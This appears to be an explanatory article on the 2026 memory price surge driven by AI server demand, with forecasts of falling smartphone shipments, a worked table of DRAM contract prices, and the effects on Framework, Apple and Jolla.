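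GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026) calculates from these percentages that for every 100 phones manufacturers shipped in 2025, they would ship about 81 in 2027 and 86 in 2028. The August forecast implied about 85 and 89. Counterpoint has therefore cut its 2027 forecast by roughly 45 million phones in three months.

Smartphone shipments fell by 20–22% in the third quarter. IDC counted 255.3 million phones, a record 22% drop (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Omdia counted 254.7 million, a 20% drop, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. Counterpoint also reported a 20% drop (Singh, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*). Shipments had fallen by only 3.1% in the first quarter, when manufacturers shipped phones early to get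 ahead of price increases.

Phone makers had been more hopeful: *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that they thought shipments might fall by less than 10% for the year. They had an incentive to sound confident, because shops and investors were deciding how much money to put into phones. After the third quarter, their estimate looked far too optimistic.

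Omdia also found that shops were cautious about restocking for the holidays because more expensive phones tie up more money. A shop with €50,000 for stock can buy 100 phones at €500 each, but only 80 if the price rises 25%. It may well then drop slow-selling models, which would be bad for small brands.

Counterpoint expects fewer phone brands to survive the downturn. It also expects the 2028 recovery to favour the largest manufacturers, because they can secure parts and financing more easily. Jolla's business may therefore not improve that year.

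### Contract prices rose more slowly but kept rising

At the start of 2026, TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by 55–60% in the first quarter. TrendForce (2026) raised that forecast to 90–95% on 2 February, and its later figure was 93–98%.

东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives an increase of about 80% for the second quarter, based on press reports that TrendForce had cited. The increases then became much smaller. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast 13% to 18% for the third quarter, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected 10% to 15% for the fourth. Flash was expected to rise slightly faster than DRAM that quarter, by 15% to 20%.

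On 18 November TrendForce also gave estimates for each quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The table applies the middle of each estimated range to a part that cost $20 at the end of 2025.

| Quarter | Change from the previous quarter | Price of the part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2026 | Up 93–98% | $39 |
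| Second quarter of 2026 | Up about 80% | $70 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Up 13–18% | $81 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecast) | Up 10–15% | $91 |
| First quarter of 2027 (forecast) | Up 5–10% | $98 |
| Second quarter of 2027 (forecast) | Up 3–8% | $104 |
| Third quarter of 2027 (forecast) | Up 0–5% | $106 |
| Fourth quarter of 2027 (forecast) | Up 0–5% | $109 |

In the table, price rises slow from 95% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the fourth, but the 12% applies to a much higher price. The first-quarter rise added $19 to the price of the part, and the fourth-quarter rise still adds $10. If prices stop rising at the end of 2027, the part will still cost more than five times as much as it did two years earlier.

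The price would have to fall by 78% to get from $91 back to $20. A fall of 60%, like the one in 1996, would leave it at about $37. The $20 starting price already includes the steep increase at the end of 2025.

The second-quarter figure is the least certain in the table. The same press reports put the increases at about 40% in the third quarter and 20% in the fourth, well above TrendForce's own forecasts, perhaps because the reports and forecasts cover different products or customers. With those increases, the part would cost $118 by the end of 2026. But the table's third-quarter price, 4.1 times the starting price, agrees fairly well with two other estimates. Counterpoint reported in September that memory prices had risen fourfold since the end of 2025, and IDC (2026) reported in August that DRAM and flash cost more than four times as much as a year earlier.

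Phone memory prices rose a little more slowly than other DRAM prices in the third quarter. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) projected an increase of only 8% to 13%, because phone makers had largely finished restocking and their sales were weak. Samsung slowed its increases because its prices were already so high, while SK Hynix and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT had more room to catch up.

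Phone memory keeps getting more expensive even though phone makers need less of it. TrendForce's explanation, reported in 蘇 (2026), *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, is that memory makers are still moving production from phones to servers. If phone makers wanted 20% less memory, for example, but suppliers made 25% less of it for them, the shortage would get worse. Counterpoint expects LPDDR prices to rise again in early 2027.

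PC makers were still buying actively in October, although TrendForce expected higher prices to reduce laptop sales. Memory makers had promised them and the module makers a certain quantity for each quarter of 2026, but PC makers worried that they might be offered less in 2027 as more production moved to servers. A cut would also affect Framework, which gets some of its DDR5 from module makers.

PC makers are buying memory ahead for next year, which makes demand look stronger than laptop sales alone would justify. They could therefore cut their orders quickly if they stopped worrying about supply or if unsold laptops began to pile up.

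TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reports that several American cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements that limit how much suppliers can charge them. TrendForce expected these limits to make some server memory prices lag behind the market in the fourth quarter. The companies whose orders did most to cause the shortage may therefore pay less for some of their memory than a small manufacturer without a contract.

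### Framework's cheap memory runs out

On 6 November Framework raised its prices for 16 GB, 32 GB and 48 GB DDR5 modules. It had kept DDR5 prices fairly steady for several months by selling memory from its stock, but had used up some of the cheaper modules. It also raised the price of the basic versions of its ready-built Laptop 12, because it had sold those made with cheaper 8 GB modules.

Framework had already raised the prices of some ready-built Laptop 13 and Laptop 16 models at the end of September for the same reason, and expected to raise others over the following months.

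These increases don't necessarily mean that DDR5 became more expensive in the autumn, because Framework's prices lag behind the market. Framework said its 16 GB and 32 GB modules now cost about as much as those in other shops, while its 48 GB module was still cheaper. Framework had mostly lost the benefit of its older stock, at least for the two smaller sizes, so its future prices should follow the market more closely.

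Cheaper memory alone wouldn't bring Framework's laptops back to their original prices. The company also paid more for its second batch of Intel's Core Ultra X9 processors than for the first, and reported in July that Windows licences were getting more expensive.

### Apple held iPhone prices for longer

The Next Web's *AI’s memory crunch just killed a phone. Even Apple flinched* (2026) reports that in June Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, called the memory shortage "unsustainable", and Apple stopped selling its cheapest Mac mini. Cook also confirmed that price increases were unavoidable. MacTech (2026) reported estimates of iPhone price increases, from $100 on Pro models to 15% on all models. Apple had an interest in preparing its customers, and it raised MacBook prices the same month.

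But Counterpoint found that Apple still hadn't raised iPhone prices by early September. The iPhone brings in more than half of Apple's revenue, so the company had more to lose from a fall in iPhone sales than in laptop sales. Counterpoint expected the iPhone 18 series to cost more. In November it forecast that, partly because of higher prices, Apple's shipments would fall by 4% in 2027, after falling by only 1% in 2026.

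Waiting helped Apple take sales from competitors. In the third quarter it shipped as many phones as a year earlier, while Xiaomi's shipments fell 29% and OPPO's fell 39%, according to Omdia.

### Forecasts of when the shortage will end

SK Hynix's chief executive gave one of the bleakest forecasts. He said in July that 2027 would probably be the industry's most difficult year for supply and that demand could exceed production capacity beyond 2030, according to WinFuture. In 2025, his company had estimated that the shortage would last until late 2027.

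He sees orders and factory plans that outsiders don't, but SK Hynix also benefits when customers expect a long shortage, which makes them more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. His forecast for 2027 is more convincing because that year's memory has to come mainly from existing factories. The situation after 2030 depends on how much AI companies will spend and how much capacity SK Hynix's competitors will add, and he can't know either.

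Sami Pienimäki of Jolla does not expect supply to return to normal until 2028. His company buys a few thousand chips at a time, so he sees much less of the market than SK Hynix does. He also sells phones, and customers have less reason to put off buying one if they think relief is more than a year away. Still, a long shortage is bad for Jolla, and his date is close to what the research firms expect.

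IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) predicted in May that phone sales would recover by 5.5% in 2028 as memory supply returned to normal. By August, IDC expected memory prices to keep rising until at least 2028. Counterpoint also expects phone sales to recover in 2028, but thinks memory prices will stabilise around the middle of 2027. TrendForce's estimates allow for prices to stop rising in the second half of 2027. None of the three firms predicts lower prices in 2027.

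The track record of forecasting firms such as Counterpoint is a better reason for caution than their financial interests. In December 2025, Counterpoint expected phone shipments to fall by 2.1% in 2026, and it has revised its forecast for 2027 since August. These firms do sell forecasts to worried companies, but they don't earn more when memory gets more expensive.

TrendForce has published some of the strongest evidence for a long shortage. In August its *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the big cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. DRAM and flash would make up 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

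For every $100 the cloud companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would account for $93 of the 2026 amount and $202 of the 2027 amount, more than double. Higher prices would explain only part of that increase. The average DRAM price in the table above is about 48% higher in 2027 than in 2026, so the cloud companies could buy nearly 50% more memory. This is a rough estimate, because HBM and flash have their own prices. But the industry's DRAM shipments were expected to grow by only about 20% in 2026, and if growth stays near that rate, the cloud companies could get that much more memory only by taking it from other customers.

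The same forecast is also a reason to doubt that the boom can continue at this pace. Spending on everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from $105 to $95. The cloud companies would be buying far more memory but spending less on the equipment that uses it. They might instead find ways to use less memory or build fewer data centres, and either would ease the shortage sooner than SK Hynix expects.

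A fall in AI spending could bring memory prices down quickly, especially if companies cancelled the duplicate orders that Nirav Patel of Framework has described. This would help phone makers that still needed to buy, but hurt companies with a lot of expensive stock. Framework would be particularly exposed because it can't cancel its early orders.

New factories could also bring relief. In July TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were all starting up new ones and moving to more advanced manufacturing processes. However, memory makers can use the extra capacity for servers first, and in November Counterpoint saw little sign that phone makers would get more memory soon.

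China's CXMT is less committed to AI memory than the three big manufacturers, so its expansion might help phone makers sooner. However, TrendForce said in its third-quarter outlook that CXMT was raising its prices towards Samsung's. Chinese companies seem likely to benefit first. Counterpoint expects Huawei to ship 12% more phones in 2026, partly because Huawei can get components made in China, but expects high prices and limited supply to reduce Huawei's sales in 2027.

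When memory gets cheaper, device prices will probably take longer to fall. Yang Wang said in August that phones would only slowly become affordable again, because companies first have to sell those made with expensive memory. Framework's average cost would also take time to come down. Jolla could lower its prices sooner, since it buys memory for only a couple of thousand phones at a time.
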